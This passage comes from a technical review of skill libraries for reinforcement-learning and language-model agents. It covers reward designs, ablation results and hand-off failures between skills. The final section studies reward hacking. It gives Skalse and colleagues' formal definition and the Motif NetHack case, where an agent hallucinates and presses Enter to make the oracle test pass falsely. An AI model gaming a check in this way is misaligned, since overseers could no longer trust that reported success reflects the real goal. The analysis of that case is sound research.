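In *Reinforcement Learning for Self-Improving Agent with Skill Library*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2025), a different group from Voyager's, present SAGE, a method for training a model to write functions that it can reuse. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model with 32 billion parameters, and tested it on AppWorld, a simulated collection of apps that an agent operates through code. AppWorld has 750 tasks, grouped into 250 scenarios of three tasks with similar instructions.

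In SAGE, the agent writes a function for the steps it needs and calls it immediately. If the function runs without an error, the agent can save it. One task can't show whether a function is reusable, so SAGE trains the agent on chains of two tasks from the same scenario. The library starts empty, and the second task begins with whatever the agent saved in the first.

Let r₁ and r₂ be the ordinary scores for the two tasks, where 1 means success. Let u be 1 if the agent uses a function from the first task in the second, and 0 otherwise. The rewards are:

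R₁ = r₁ + u if both tasks succeed, and otherwise R₁ = r₁

R₂ = r₂ + u if the second task succeeds, and otherwise R₂ = r₂

The table covers every case, counting a failed task as 0, although the formula also allows partial scores.

| First task | Second task | Uses a function from the first | R₁ | R₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| succeeds | succeeds | yes | 2 | 2 |
| succeeds | succeeds | no | 1 | 1 |
| succeeds | fails | yes or no | 1 | 0 |
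| fails | succeeds | yes | 0 | 2 |
| fails | succeeds | no | 0 | 1 |
| fails | fails | yes or no | 0 | 0 |

The bonus in R₁ rewards the agent for writing a function that is useful later, much as SCALAR passes a later skill's reward back to an earlier one. In the fourth row, the agent earns a bonus for reusing a function from a failed task, which is reasonable because a task can fail for reasons unrelated to that function. The agent receives a separate penalty of 1 if it ends a task without writing any code.

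Before this training, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on successful examples from a stronger one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The results on AppWorld's standard test were:

| | Tasks completed | Scenarios with all three tasks completed | Steps per task | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO without a library | 69.2% | 51.8% | 16.4 | 3,613 |
| Library, with prompting only | 30.7% | 19.6% | 13.4 | 2,988 |
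| Library, after fine-tuning | 55.2% | 41.7% | 11.4 | 1,340 |
| Library, after fine-tuning and SAGE | 72.0% | 60.7% | 12.1 | 1,475 |
| The same model with its library emptied | 71.4% | 54.8% | 16.0 | 1,937 |

The last two rows isolate the effect of the stored functions. The functions hardly change how many tasks the agent completes, but they raise the share of fully completed scenarios by about six percentage points and cut the number of steps by a quarter. They account for little of the drop in tokens (the units of text a model generates). The agent uses 2,138 fewer tokens per task than GRPO, and still uses 1,676 fewer when the library is empty. The fine-tuned model was already brief, so most of the reduction probably comes from imitating Claude.

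The fine-tuning also makes SAGE harder to compare with GRPO. Without Claude's examples, the best version of SAGE completed 68.3% of tasks and 55.3% of scenarios, and neither figure was clearly different from GRPO's. But Wang and colleagues report that SAGE did significantly better than GRPO when both started from fine-tuned models.

In the main test, the agent knew which earlier tasks belonged to the same scenario. When it instead found relevant functions by comparing the wording of tasks, it did about equally well, completing 60.1% of scenarios. It completed only 56.0% when it searched by embeddings of the skills themselves, which is close to Voyager's method.

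### SkillRL: general and specific advice

Xia, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SKILLRL*, store skills as text. Each has a name, a principle and a note on when to apply it. They divide the library into two levels:

- **General skills** apply to every task in an environment, such as searching unvisited places first. All of them go into every prompt.
- **Task-specific skills** belong to one type of task. For fetching two objects, one such skill is to secure the first before looking for the second. The agent retrieves up to six of these by comparing embeddings of the task and the skills.

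The agent is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and a stronger model, OpenAI's o3, acts as its teacher. The teacher reads successful and failed runs and writes the initial skills. For a failed run, the teacher identifies where the agent went wrong, what it should have done, and what general rule would prevent the mistake. The teacher also writes examples of how to use skills, and the researchers fine-tune the agent on these. They then train the agent with GRPO, using a reward of 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise.

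SkillRL expands its library during training. After each round of validation, it finds the task types on which the agent has a low success rate and gives the teacher a sample of failures. The teacher then proposes new skills or improvements to existing ones. The library grew from 12 to 20 general skills and from 43 to 80 task-specific skills.

Xia and colleagues tested SkillRL on ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. They removed one part at a time:

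| | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| SkillRL | 89.9% | 72.7% |
| without growth during training | 84.4% | 70.3% |
| without general skills | 76.8% | 61.4% |
| without fine-tuning on the teacher's examples | 65.2% | 46.5% |
| with raw records of past runs instead of skills | 61.7% | 50.2% |
| *GRPO without a library* | 77.6% | 66.1% |

The last two rows of ablations are strong evidence that old runs are a poor substitute for short lessons, and that the agent needs to learn how to use either. SkillRL's 12.3-point gain over GRPO on ALFWorld measures the combined effect of skills and demonstrations from o3, though Xia and colleagues attribute all of it directly to the skills. The GRPO agent had no such demonstrations, and SkillRL without them scored 12.4 points below GRPO.

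On a set of seven question-answering tests that require web searches, SkillRL averaged 47.1%, compared with 43.1% for the best earlier method.

### Skill1: every signal from the task outcome

SkillRL depends on o3 to write its skills and on a fixed embedding search to choose them. In *Skill1* by Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), the agent's own 7-billion-parameter model writes and chooses the skills, starting from an empty library. It writes a search query, ranks the skills that a fixed encoder returns, performs the task with the top-ranked skill in its prompt, and then writes a new skill, which is added to the library only if the task succeeded.

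All the training signals come from one number, the outcome r, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure:

- **Using a skill.** The reward for the agent's actions, and for the search query before them, is r.
- **Choosing a skill.** Each stored skill s has a running average of outcomes, U(s). After a run, every skill that the search returned gets the update U(s) ← (1 − α) U(s) + α r, where α sets how quickly old results fade. The model earns more when its ranking agrees with the order of these averages.
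- **Writing a skill.** The reward is r − Û, where Û is the highest running average among the skills returned.

For example, suppose the best available skill has an average of 0.9. Writing a new skill then earns only 0.1 on a success, because the library already handles such tasks well. If the best average is 0.3, writing a new skill earns 0.7 on a success.

These signals are easy to compute but indirect. The model writes its new skill after the run's outcome is settled, so a clear lesson and a useless one earn the same reward. The text's quality affects U(s) only later, and U(s) trains the model's choice of skills but not its writing. The averages also rise for skills that the search returned but the agent did not use, and a skill that is often retrieved for easy tasks will look effective.

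Skill1 reached 97.5% on ALFWorld and 82.9% on WebShop. On ALFWorld, success fell to 90.2% without the rewards for both choosing and writing skills, and to 80.9% without the library. But the library filled to its limit of 5,000 skills by step 100, when each training step took about 1.7 times as long as with GRPO alone.

### Skill-V: contracts that experience can contradict

A skill in SkillRL or Skill1 has no test of its own, so a wrong skill can stay in the library unless something better displaces it. *Skill-V* (Ma, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reintroduces a kind of test by treating each skill as a contract that combines the usual advice with a rubric, a checklist of what a run should look like if the advice is sound. The rubric specifies when the skill applies and lists weighted criteria, such as required steps and forbidden actions. Some criteria are hard, so a run that violates any of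 them fails the rubric.

After a run, Skill-V pools the criteria of all the skills that applied and calculates:

score = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all the criteria

A run passes if it scores at least 0.7 and breaks no hard criterion. Skill-V then compares this verdict with what happened:

| | Task succeeded | Task failed |
|---|---|---|
| **Run passed the rubric** | they agree | the rubric may be too permissive |
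| **Run failed the rubric** | the rubric may be too strict | they agree, but the advice may need repair |

Suppose a skill for heating food has three equally weighted criteria: pick up the food, open the microwave and heat the food. If the game lets the agent heat food without opening the door, a successful run can meet only two of the criteria, so it scores 0.67 and fails the rubric. A language model then proposes a revision, such as removing the door criterion. The model also adds new skills after failed tasks, and these start without a rubric.

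Skill-V accepts a revised rubric only if it preserves the skill's meaning and does no worse than the old one on stored runs. The new rubric's verdicts must differ from the outcomes no more often, it must reject no more of the successful runs, and its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures) must be no lower. A change to a hard criterion must also improve at least one of these measures.

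This rubric predicts whether the whole task will succeed, so unlike SCALAR's completion tests, it doesn't establish that a single skill did its part. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that disagreement doesn't show which skill caused a success or failure. When they used the rubric as an extra reward, success on ALFWorld fell from 95.3% to 93.8%, probably too small a change to mean much.

All the systems in the following table started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

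| | ALFWorld | WebShop | Skills at the end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 77.6% | 66.1% | none |
| GiGPO, a refinement of GRPO | 90.8% | 72.8% | none |
| SkillRL | 89.9% | 72.7% | 100 |
| Skill1 | 97.5% | 82.9% | 5,000 |
| Skill-V | 95.3% | 85.9% | about 200 |

GiGPO matched SkillRL without storing anything, so better training can replace much of what a library provides. Skill-V came close to Skill1 on ALFWorld and beat it on WebShop with a far smaller library, although the two libraries' entries are not directly comparable.

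Skill-V's ablations are harder to interpret. Success on ALFWorld was 73.4% with a library that never changed, 68.8% when the system could only add skills, and 67.2% when it could add skills and revise them after failures but not after successes. Removing the check on revisions gave 75.0%. All four results are below the 77.6% that GRPO reached without a library. Skill-V accepted only 10 revisions with the check and 46 without it. It would be surprising if so few revisions explained a gain of 20 points, and the result needs replication.

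### When advice makes an agent worse

Skills can lower an agent's performance if its model has not learned to use them. In SAGE, the untrained Qwen model completed 34.7% of AppWorld tasks with an empty library and 30.7% with skills. SkillRL without fine-tuning also did worse than an agent with no skills.

Irrelevant advice is another cause. For example, "heat the food" and "cool the food" are similar as text, but an agent that follows the wrong one will fail. Skill-V first retrieves skills by similarity, then checks their conditions, and finally asks a language model whether each one suits the task. It discards a skill only when the model is confident that the skill doesn't apply, which happened for 29.6% of the skills retrieved during training. The success rate on ALFWorld was 95.3% with all three stages, 89.1% without the language model's check, and 71.9% with similarity alone.

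The benefit of a skill library also varies widely between environments. When Ma and colleagues changed only the library of the fully trained Skill-V model, it completed 78.6% of ALFWorld tasks with no skills, 89.0% with the initial library and 95.3% with the final one. Emptying SAGE's library lowered its AppWorld score by less than one point. Part of the gap may come from training, since a model that always had skills in its prompt may do unusually badly without them.

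### Bonuses for using skills

SkillRL, Skill1 and the standard version of Skill-V give no extra reward for using a skill. SAGE and *ARISE* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026), which applies skill libraries to mathematics, do. An ARISE skill is a note of at most 220 characters, for example that when both sides of an equation are powers of the same base, the exponents must be equal. A wrong answer gets a reward of 0, a correct answer without a skill gets 1, and a correct answer with a skill gets 2.

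Such a bonus can reward needless use, because it goes to any success that involves a skill, including one the agent would have achieved anyway. Both systems withhold it when the task fails, which removes the incentive to use skills at random, but an agent can still gain by using a skill that makes success less likely. If the agent succeeds with probability p unaided and q with a skill, its expected reward is p without the skill and 2q with it, so using the skill is better whenever q is more than half of p. An agent that solves 90% of problems unaided and only 50% with a skill would average a reward of 0.9 without the skill and 1.0 with it. The same calculation applies to the second task in SAGE. If the bonus were 0.1 instead of 1, this agent would gain from using the skill only if q were above 82%.

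GRPO adds a further effect, which Li and colleagues point out. Suppose that of eight attempts at a problem, five are correct with a skill, two are correct without one and one is wrong:

| | Advantage with rewards of 0 and 1 | Advantage with rewards of 0, 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct with a skill | 0.38 | 0.71 |
| Correct without a skill | 0.38 | −0.71 |
| Wrong | −2.65 | −2.12 |

With the bonus, training makes the correct unaided solutions less likely. SAGE can have the same effect when the second tasks in a group all succeed, because those that don't reuse a function receive less than the average reward.

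ARISE has a second safeguard. The model calculates how probable each stored skill's text is, given the problem, and converts these figures into shares that add up to 1. If no skill has a share of at least 0.35, the model works without one. Varying this threshold changed accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, by the equivalent of less than half a problem. Accuracy was 55.2% when the model had a skill in 89% of attempts, 56.4% at 73%, and 55.0% at 42%, so using skills more often did not always improve the score.

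Replacing the bonus with a plain reward cut skill use from 73% to 31%. It also lowered accuracy from 56.4% to 54.7% on the AIME and from 28.0% to 25.7% on Omni-MATH, a much larger set of harder problems. The bonus clearly increased skill use and seems to have helped accuracy, but the method as printed does not explain how. The threshold depends only on the problem and the library, so either all attempts at a problem would have a skill or none would. A group with rewards of 2 and 0 has the same advantages as one with rewards of 1 and 0, so the bonus would have no effect. Li and colleagues do not explain how correct answers with and without a skill come to appear in the same group.

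ARISE's overall gains are modest. With the language model Qwen3-4B, it averaged 26.8% over four areas of Omni-MATH, compared with 23.9% for GRPO. Li and colleagues write that ARISE beat every other method on every test with this model, but in their results another variant of GRPO scored slightly higher on the 2025 AIME and on geometry.

In SAGE, use is easier to verify because the agent must call a function it wrote in the previous task. Removing the bonus for reuse lowered the share of completed scenarios from 60.7% to 55.4% and raised the number of steps from 12.1 to 13.1. On the whole, then, the bonus rewarded reuse that saved work. It could still reward calling a trivial function in a task that would have succeeded without the call.

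To rule that out, a system would have to compare the same task with and without the skill. ARISE comes close by measuring how much a skill's text raises the model's probability of producing a known correct solution. A skill that often accompanies correct answers but scores low on this measure has probably just been matched with easy problems. The calculation needs two extra passes through the model for each skill-solution pair, so ARISE runs it only once every 100 steps, for monitoring, and does not use it in the reward.

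## How well skills carry over to new tasks and new combinations

A skill library is worth building only if its skills work beyond the tasks that produced them. Researchers call this generalisation, a word that covers four different claims. Skills may work in an order the agent has never practised. They may keep working when the rules of the game change, for example when a recipe needs more wood. They may succeed from starting states absent from their training. Finally, an agent that already has skills may learn new ones faster than an agent that starts with none.

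An agent can do well on one of these and badly on another, and the cases so far support different claims:

| Claim | Case | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New combinations | MAXQ | one Navigate subtask serves both Get and Put, within a single task |
| | Neary and colleagues | reused skills met their target in a new environment, as predicted |
| | MaestroMotif | 24.8% success on Golden Exit with five fixed skills |
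| | CODE-SHARP | average score of 50.5 on four benchmark tasks |
| Changed rules | SCALAR | diamonds in 86.7% of episodes after a change to the table recipe |
| Unfamiliar starting states | Plan4MC | 54% instead of 42% on tree tasks, after training skills from where the finding-skill ended |
| Faster learning | Voyager | diamond pickaxe in a new world after 19 prompting rounds instead of 36 |

The Plan4MC row shows the gain from a remedy for skills starting in states they had not trained on. The size of that gain indicates how much the problem had been reducing the skills' performance.

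### Why hand-offs fail

A skill's success rate is an average over the states in which it starts, as in the example of mining stone by day and at night:

success rate = Σ d(s) · p(s)

Here p(s) is the probability of success from state s, and d(s) is the share of attempts that start there. The designer sets d during training, but in a chain of skills, d depends on where the previous skill stops. The average success rate then usually falls, because p(s) tends to be lowest in states where the policy has had little or no practice.

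*Adversarial Skill Chaining for Long-Horizon Robot Manipulation via Terminal State Regularization* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2021) shows how this happens. A simulated robot arm learned to assemble an IKEA table and an IKEA chair, with one skill for each of four steps. In training, the parts started within 2 cm and 3 degrees of their standard positions. But while attaching one part, the arm can push another far outside that range. The skill still passes its completion test, and the next skill starts from a layout it wasn't trained on.

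One remedy is to train the next skill from those layouts too, but a skill that starts from more varied states also tends to finish in more varied states. Each later skill in the chain then has to cover a wider range of starting states than the one before it.

Some starting states are also hard to practise from. *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments* (Henaff, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2025) points out that an agent may reach them only after it has mastered and coordinated other skills. MaestroMotif's Merchant skill had this difficulty because it needs a shop.

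### Skill chaining: working backwards from the goal

Konidaris and Barto, in *Skill Discovery in Continuous Reinforcement Learning Domains using Skill Chaining* (2009), made each skill end where the next one is known to work. Their method builds the chain from its last skill to its first:

1. The agent acts without skills until it happens to reach the goal of the task.
2. It creates a skill for reaching the goal. The skill reward is the task reward plus a bonus for arriving.
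3. It tries the skill from different states. A classifier learns to distinguish states from which the skill reaches the goal within 250 steps from states where it fails. The states it predicts to be successful form the skill's initiation set.
4. This initiation set becomes the target of a new skill, and the process repeats until the chain extends back to the start.

Skill chaining is meant to make each skill end in a state where the next can start, as Neary and colleagues required. But it uses a classifier trained on experience to decide where a skill can start, so this is guaranteed only where the classifier is right. If a target can be reached in several ways, the method can create several skills for it, and the chain becomes a tree.

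Konidaris and Barto tested skill chaining on a pinball game, in which the agent steers a ball around obstacles into a hole. The agent loses 5 points for each push and 1 for each step without a push, and earns 10,000 for reaching the hole. Over 100 runs, agents that used skill chaining did significantly better by episode 50 than agents without skills, and consistently found good solutions by episode 250. The paper reports curves of total reward but no success rates.

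Other agents began with skills that skill chaining had already learned in the same game. From the start, they earned far more than agents without skills ever averaged. So the finished skills were useful apart from any benefit of the process that created them. This supports the claim about faster learning, but only for a repeat of the same task.

Konidaris and Barto attribute the gain to simpler value estimates. A skill estimates values only in its own part of the game, so it used 256 features per action, compared with 625 for the whole task. They expect no benefit in tasks where a simple estimate is good enough.

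The method's weak point is its first step. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a textbook-style overview, notes that the task must have an explicit goal state, which the agent has to find without any skills. Random play in Crafter practically never produces a stone pickaxe, so a chain built backwards from the pickaxe would almost never get started. SCALAR and CODE-SHARP avoid this problem by building skills forwards from what the agent can already do.

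### Rewarding good end states

Lee and colleagues keep the order of skills fixed and change where each skill ends. Their method, T-STAR, first trains each skill alone. It then continues training each skill from the end states of the previous one and adds a reward, called terminal-state regularisation, for ending where the next skill can start.

To calculate the added reward, T-STAR trains a small network, the discriminator, for each skill. The discriminator learns to output 1 for states from which its skill has succeeded, and 0 for states in which the previous skill ended. The reward for skill i is:

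Rᵢ = λ₁ · subtask reward + λ₂ · imitation reward + λ₃ · Dᵢ₊₁(s)

- The imitation reward is higher when the arm moves as it does in recorded demonstrations, of which there are 200 for each part.
- Dᵢ₊₁(s) is the output of the next skill's discriminator for the new state s. It counts only if skill i has just succeeded.
- λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃ set the weight of each term.

The last term is similar to Dietterich's pseudo-reward, which also scores the states in which a subtask can end. In T-STAR the scores come from data, so a programmer doesn't have to guess them. But they measure only whether an end state resembles states from which the next skill has succeeded, not how much reward will follow.

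The comparison method, policy sequencing, trains each skill from the previous skill's end states without the added reward. The table also includes the best agent that learned one policy for the whole assembly. Completing one of the four steps counts as 25% progress.

| | Single policy | Policy sequencing | T-STAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table: average progress | 21% | 63% | 90% |
| Table: fully assembled | not reported | 59% | 87% |
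| Chair: average progress | 22% | 77% | 89% |
| Chair: fully assembled | not reported | 0% | 56% |

With policy sequencing, the agent learned the first three of the chair task's four steps but not the last. Its reported success rate is zero, but its average progress is above 75%, the most an agent could average without ever finishing. The true success rate may therefore be a little above zero.

Lee and colleagues also compared the third chair skill's end states at several points in training. With policy sequencing, these states spread out as the skill learned to handle more starting states, while with T-STAR they became more concentrated. This supports the explanation that varied end states, not just the difficulty of the fourth step, caused the failures.

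The experiment was easier than most game tasks. The environment signalled when each step was complete, and the arm returned to its starting pose after every step, which removed one source of variation. Each skill also had only one successor. In a library where a skill may have many successors, T-STAR's added reward would have to favour end states that suit all of them, or the library would need several versions of the skill.

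### Policy sketches: known skills in new tasks

*Modular Multitask Reinforcement Learning with Policy Sketches* (Andreas, Klein and Levine, 2016) reports an early controlled test of skills in new combinations. A policy sketch is a list of skill names for a task. In the paper's Minecraft-like crafting game, for example, the sketches for making planks and making sticks both begin with "get wood". The agent does not know what the names mean, has no test for whether a skill is complete, and gets a reward only when it finishes the whole task.

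Each name in a sketch has its own small network, which chooses either an ordinary action or a stop action that passes control to the next name. The "get wood" network trains on every task whose sketch includes its name, so it earns reward consistently only by doing something useful in all of them. Training starts with short sketches and moves on to longer ones once the agent does well.

Andreas and colleagues held back two tasks of four skills each and trained the agent on the rest. They then tested whether it could do the new tasks without further training when given each task's sketch. In a second test, the agent had no sketch and had to learn by trial and error which skills to call.

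| | Training tasks | New tasks, with sketch | New tasks, without sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network per skill | 89% | 77% | 76% |
| One network that receives the whole sketch | 49% | 1% | not applicable |
| One network per task | 44% | not applicable | 1% |
| Option-critic, which discovers its own skills | 47% | not applicable | 42% |

If the four skills succeeded independently, a 77% success rate would mean each succeeded about 94% of the time. The drop from 89% may be partly due to length, because some training tasks had shorter sketches. The results are strong evidence that skills work in new combinations within one game, although two tasks are a small sample.

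This comparison is weaker evidence that every skill needs its own network, because its single network received the entire sketch and had to infer which part applied. ARM-FM and CODE-SHARP give their single network the active skill as input, and both have solved tasks that the network was not directly trained on. Language models can now also write the sketches, so a person no longer has to supply one for each task.

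### SkillHack: when the skills do not quite fit

Policy sketches were tested with skills learned in similar tasks. In *Hierarchical Kickstarting for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, Matthews, Samvelyan and colleagues (2022) instead trained skills separately and measured how much they helped with harder tasks. Their benchmark, SkillHack, has 16 small NetHack environments for learning skills and eight tasks that combine them. In one task, the agent has to pick up a sword, wield it and kill a monster. The agent gains 1 point for succeeding and loses 1 for failing or dying.

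They compared three ways of using the trained skills:

- **Options.** The skills stay fixed, and a selector learns which one should act at each step.
- **Kickstarting.** A new policy, the student, learns from the task reward while also imitating the skills, which act as its teachers. All teachers have equal weight.
- **Hierarchical kickstarting.** The student imitates the teachers with weights that depend on the current state.

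The last method adds the following term to the student's training loss:

loss = λ · H( Σₖ w(k | s) πₖ(· | s) ‖ π(· | s) )

Here πₖ is the policy of teacher k, w(k | s) is its weight in state s, and π is the student's policy. The cross-entropy H grows as the student's action probabilities move away from the weighted average of the teachers'. The coefficient λ falls from 10 to 1 early in training, so the student gradually relies more on the task reward. Unlike a fixed option, the student can learn actions that no teacher would choose.

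After 200 million steps, hierarchical kickstarting succeeded in 56% of episodes on average, kickstarting in 41% and options in 32%. Ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress. Results varied widely between tasks. Each of the three methods failed on at least two tasks, and none could solve the one in which the agent has to put on armour and cross a bridge past sea monsters. Options did best on a task where the agent has to use either daggers or a wand, depending on which it finds.

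Matthews and colleagues trained a skill for walking blind with a potion that causes blindness, but the task that needed the skill blindfolds the player with a towel. The two kinds of blindness produce different observations, so the skill was useless. With hierarchical kickstarting, the agent learned to ignore the skill and solved the task anyway. With options, the agent made no significant progress, perhaps because the selector had no other skill that could solve the task.

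Matthews and colleagues also tested poorly matched sets of skills on six of the tasks. With options, adding a useless skill reduced performance slightly, but removing a useful one reduced it a lot. Both forms of kickstarting did better with a useful skill missing than with a useless one added. In one failed run with an extra skill, the student copied its teachers almost perfectly but never found the task reward. Matthews and colleagues conclude that it may be better to develop a small set of essential skills than to cover everything that might be useful.

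This finding is relevant to libraries that grow without limit, but it comes from methods that imitate every teacher they are given. A selector that can check preconditions, as in CODE-SHARP, does not have to copy irrelevant skills.

Later researchers relied more on language models for choosing skills. *LLM Augmented Hierarchical Agents* (2023) used one in its agent's hierarchy for two SkillHack tasks. MaestroMotif later trained its skills in the full game of NetHack, where the agent would use them, which avoids the mismatch between the two kinds of blindness.

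### The case against hierarchy

In these tests, the agent must work out which skills to use and how. Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, question whether the agent needs separate levels. If it can see the full state of the world, a single policy that makes a new choice at every step can be optimal. Splitting that policy into skills cannot raise the best possible score, so any benefit must come from easier learning or better exploration.

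Nachum and colleagues studied four tasks in which a simulated four-legged robot had to walk through a maze or push blocks. Hierarchical agents performed well, while ordinary agents made almost no progress. To find out why, the researchers trained an ordinary agent, which they called the shadow agent, with 30% of its training data coming from the hierarchical agent's experience. The shadow agent did about as well as the hierarchical agent on three tasks and slightly worse on the fourth, provided that its value updates used rewards from several steps at a time.

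They then replaced the hierarchy with simpler ways to explore:

- **Explore & Exploit** alternates between a policy that seeks the task reward and one that walks to random goals.
- **Switching Ensemble** trains five policies on the task reward and picks one at random every few steps.

Two simpler systems, neither of which learns a policy for choosing the next behaviour, each matched the hierarchical agent on three of the four tasks. Nachum and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit of hierarchy in these tasks came from exploration. A simpler system could therefore provide much of that benefit.

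The shadow agent is good evidence that one policy can learn these tasks from suitable experience. But the hierarchical agent had to produce that experience, so the result doesn't show that skills are unnecessary. Explore & Exploit also still trains a policy to reach goals, which is close to a goal-conditioned skill. Even if skills help mainly with exploration, they are still valuable in games such as Craftax, because exploration is where ordinary agents fail.

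Nachum and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only a few kinds of hierarchy and did not measure transfer to new tasks. Transfer is the main reason to keep a skill library after training.

A poor hierarchy can also slow learning. MAXQ without state abstraction learned more slowly than flat Q-learning, and skill chaining briefly lowered performance early in training on the second version of the pinball game. These setbacks matter most when the agent faces only one task and so can't reuse what it has learned.

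### A reply from larger experiments

Earlier comparisons usually trained hierarchical agents for millions of steps, partly because their software was slow. Henaff and colleagues measured training speeds on NetHack. Four earlier hierarchical programs ran at between 55 and 1,200 steps per second, compared with 43,000 for their own method, Scalable Option Learning (SOL), and 50,000 for an agent with one policy. They trained SOL on NetHack for 30 billion steps, which took about two weeks. At 1,200 steps per second, the same training would have taken more than nine months.

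SOL trains the selector and the skills at the same time in a single network. The selector chooses a skill and how many steps to run it for. It learns from the task reward, while each skill learns from its own reward.

When the selector switches to another skill, SOL calculates the rest of the old skill's value as if that skill had continued:

value target = skill rewards until the switch + γᴺ · V(s′)

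V is the skill's own value estimate, s′ is the state at the switch, and N is the number of steps before the switch. In SCALAR, the value at a hand-off comes from the next skill. SOL uses the current skill's estimate, so that skill has no incentive to end in a state that suits the next one. But it trains from the states that other skills leave behind, so it sees more varied starting states, and the selector can learn when to switch.

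The experiments separate the effect of hierarchy from the effect of extra rewards. Henaff and colleagues compared SOL with three other agents:

- one policy trained on the task reward;
- one policy trained on a weighted sum of the task reward and the skill rewards;
- a selector and skills, all trained on the task reward alone.

In one test, the agent had to fight a crowd of zombies and retreat to a temple to heal. The skill rewards were changes in score and health. The other three agents levelled off at about five kills, while SOL kept improving. On the full game of NetHack, the other three scored about the same as each other. SOL surpassed them and still seemed to be improving after 30 billion steps. In a maze where the agent first had to move away from the goal, SOL succeeded about 70% of the time and the others stayed at zero.

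The most informative comparison is with the agent that had one policy and both kinds of reward, because it had the same prior knowledge as SOL. Henaff and colleagues explain that a constant reward for health discourages fighting. With separate skills, the agent can pursue score while it is healthy and switch to recovery when it is not. The agent with a hierarchy but no skill rewards also failed to improve on a single policy. In these tasks, hierarchy and skill rewards helped only when used together.

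Henaff and colleagues also tested an agent without hand-designed skill rewards. They kept one skill for the task reward and rewarded the others for reaching states that made the skills easy to tell apart. The agent learned more slowly but eventually performed about as well on two small NetHack tasks.

These results answer the objection that a single policy would do just as well with the same extra rewards. They do not settle whether exploration explains the advantage, because Henaff and colleagues did not include a shadow agent, Explore & Exploit or Switching Ensemble. Agents with one policy solved all the standard mazes after enough training, which supports part of Nachum and colleagues' argument.

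The choice of task therefore matters a great deal. *Discovering Temporal Structure* discusses the domains that suit hierarchical methods particularly well, which implies that others suit them less. It concentrates on skills that agents discover from data, whereas most of the libraries in the seven cases begin with skills that a person or a language model has already named. Evidence about one kind of system may not apply to the other.

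### Outside the training game

Almost all tests of transfer use the same game in which the skills were trained. A new task may have a new map, goal or sequence, but the actions, objects and controls usually remain the same. The language models' knowledge did carry over between games, but it was sometimes harmful, as when they applied Minecraft's recipes to Craftax.

Most tests also give the agent or its selector a readable description of the world. SkillHack supplies map symbols and an inventory, and Lee and colleagues gave their robot the exact position of every piece of furniture. Even Plan4MC, whose policies worked from images, relied on lidar and the inventory. These tests don't measure the mistakes a selector could make if it had to judge from a camera image whether a table was nearby.

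Commercial robots still have a limited ability to reuse skills. Jena and colleagues describe an online store run by the robot maker Unitree, where owners can download motions for different robot models. These skills replay fixed movements, so they cannot, for example, adjust the robot's grip to suit each piece of fruit. Jena and colleagues list adapting skills, combining them and transferring them between different robot bodies among the open problems.

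## How an error in one skill's reward spreads to others

Reusing a skill also reuses any error in its reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, define such errors by comparing two rewards, the one the designer wrote and the one the designer really wants. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the expected discounted totals that policy π earns under each. The pair is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

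J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

In other words, switching from π to π′ improves the score as written and makes the real result worse.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and gets a reward for each room:

| Real value (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Reward as written | Hackable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | no | the omitted room is worth no more than either of the others |
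| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | yes | the attic alone scores higher than the other two rooms together |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | no | any two rooms are worth more than any one |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | yes | attic and bedroom score 2 and are worth 2.5; the kitchen scores 1 and is worth 3 |

The two safe rows assume that the robot either always cleans a room or never does. If it may also act at random, the first row becomes hackable. Cleaning the attic half the time and nothing else scores 0.5 and is worth 0.5, while always cleaning only the kitchen scores 0 and is worth 1. Skalse and colleagues prove that, in general, once all random policies are allowed, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if both rank every policy the same way or one of them is constant.

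Almost every skill reward is hackable in this sense, because it leaves out most of what the designer cares about. But the definition is deliberately strict, since a reward counts as hackable if a harmful switch exists, even if training would never make it. Skalse and colleagues cite an experimental study in which training on flawed rewards led to hacking in five of nine settings.

Under this definition, if two rewards are each unhackable with respect to the same intended reward, their sum is too, because whenever the sum rises, at least one of the two has risen, so the intended reward cannot have fallen. This argument assumes one intended reward and one fixed set of policies. Skill libraries usually meet neither condition, because each skill has its own goal, and training on several rewards can produce policies that training on any one of them would never reach.

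### Misalignment by composition

New policies of this kind appeared in experiments with Motif, a method that turns a language model's preferences between NetHack messages into a reward. In one task, the agent earned 50 points for finding the oracle, a character several levels down in the dungeon. Agents trained on the sum of this reward and Motif's reward succeeded about 30% of the time. Nobody had previously reported progress on this task without human demonstrations. But Klissarov and colleagues found that these agents almost never left the first level.

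The task's completion test checks only whether the oracle's symbol is next to the agent's symbol on the screen, as D'Oro explains in *Wireheading and misalignment by composition on NetHack*, a post about the experiment by one of its two lead authors. The agent had learned to satisfy it as follows:

1. It survived, often for thousands of turns, until it met a yellow mold, a monster whose corpse causes hallucinations.
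2. It killed the mold and ate the corpse. Other monsters then appeared on its screen as random characters.
3. It stood next to a monster without attacking, until the monster happened to look like the oracle.

A reader of the post objected that the last step should be nearly impossible. NetHack has about 385 kinds of monster, so the agent would need to spend about 137 turns beside a creature that is free to attack to have a 30% chance of seeing the oracle. One of the lead authors then found that the agent was pressing Enter, which changes the hallucinated character without advancing game time.

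Neither reward produced this behaviour alone:

| Reward | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| oracle task only | never found the oracle, real or hallucinated |
| Motif's reward only | explored, fought and gained experience, going deeper when it was fairly safe |
| both | survived long enough to find a hallucinogen, then used it to pass the test |

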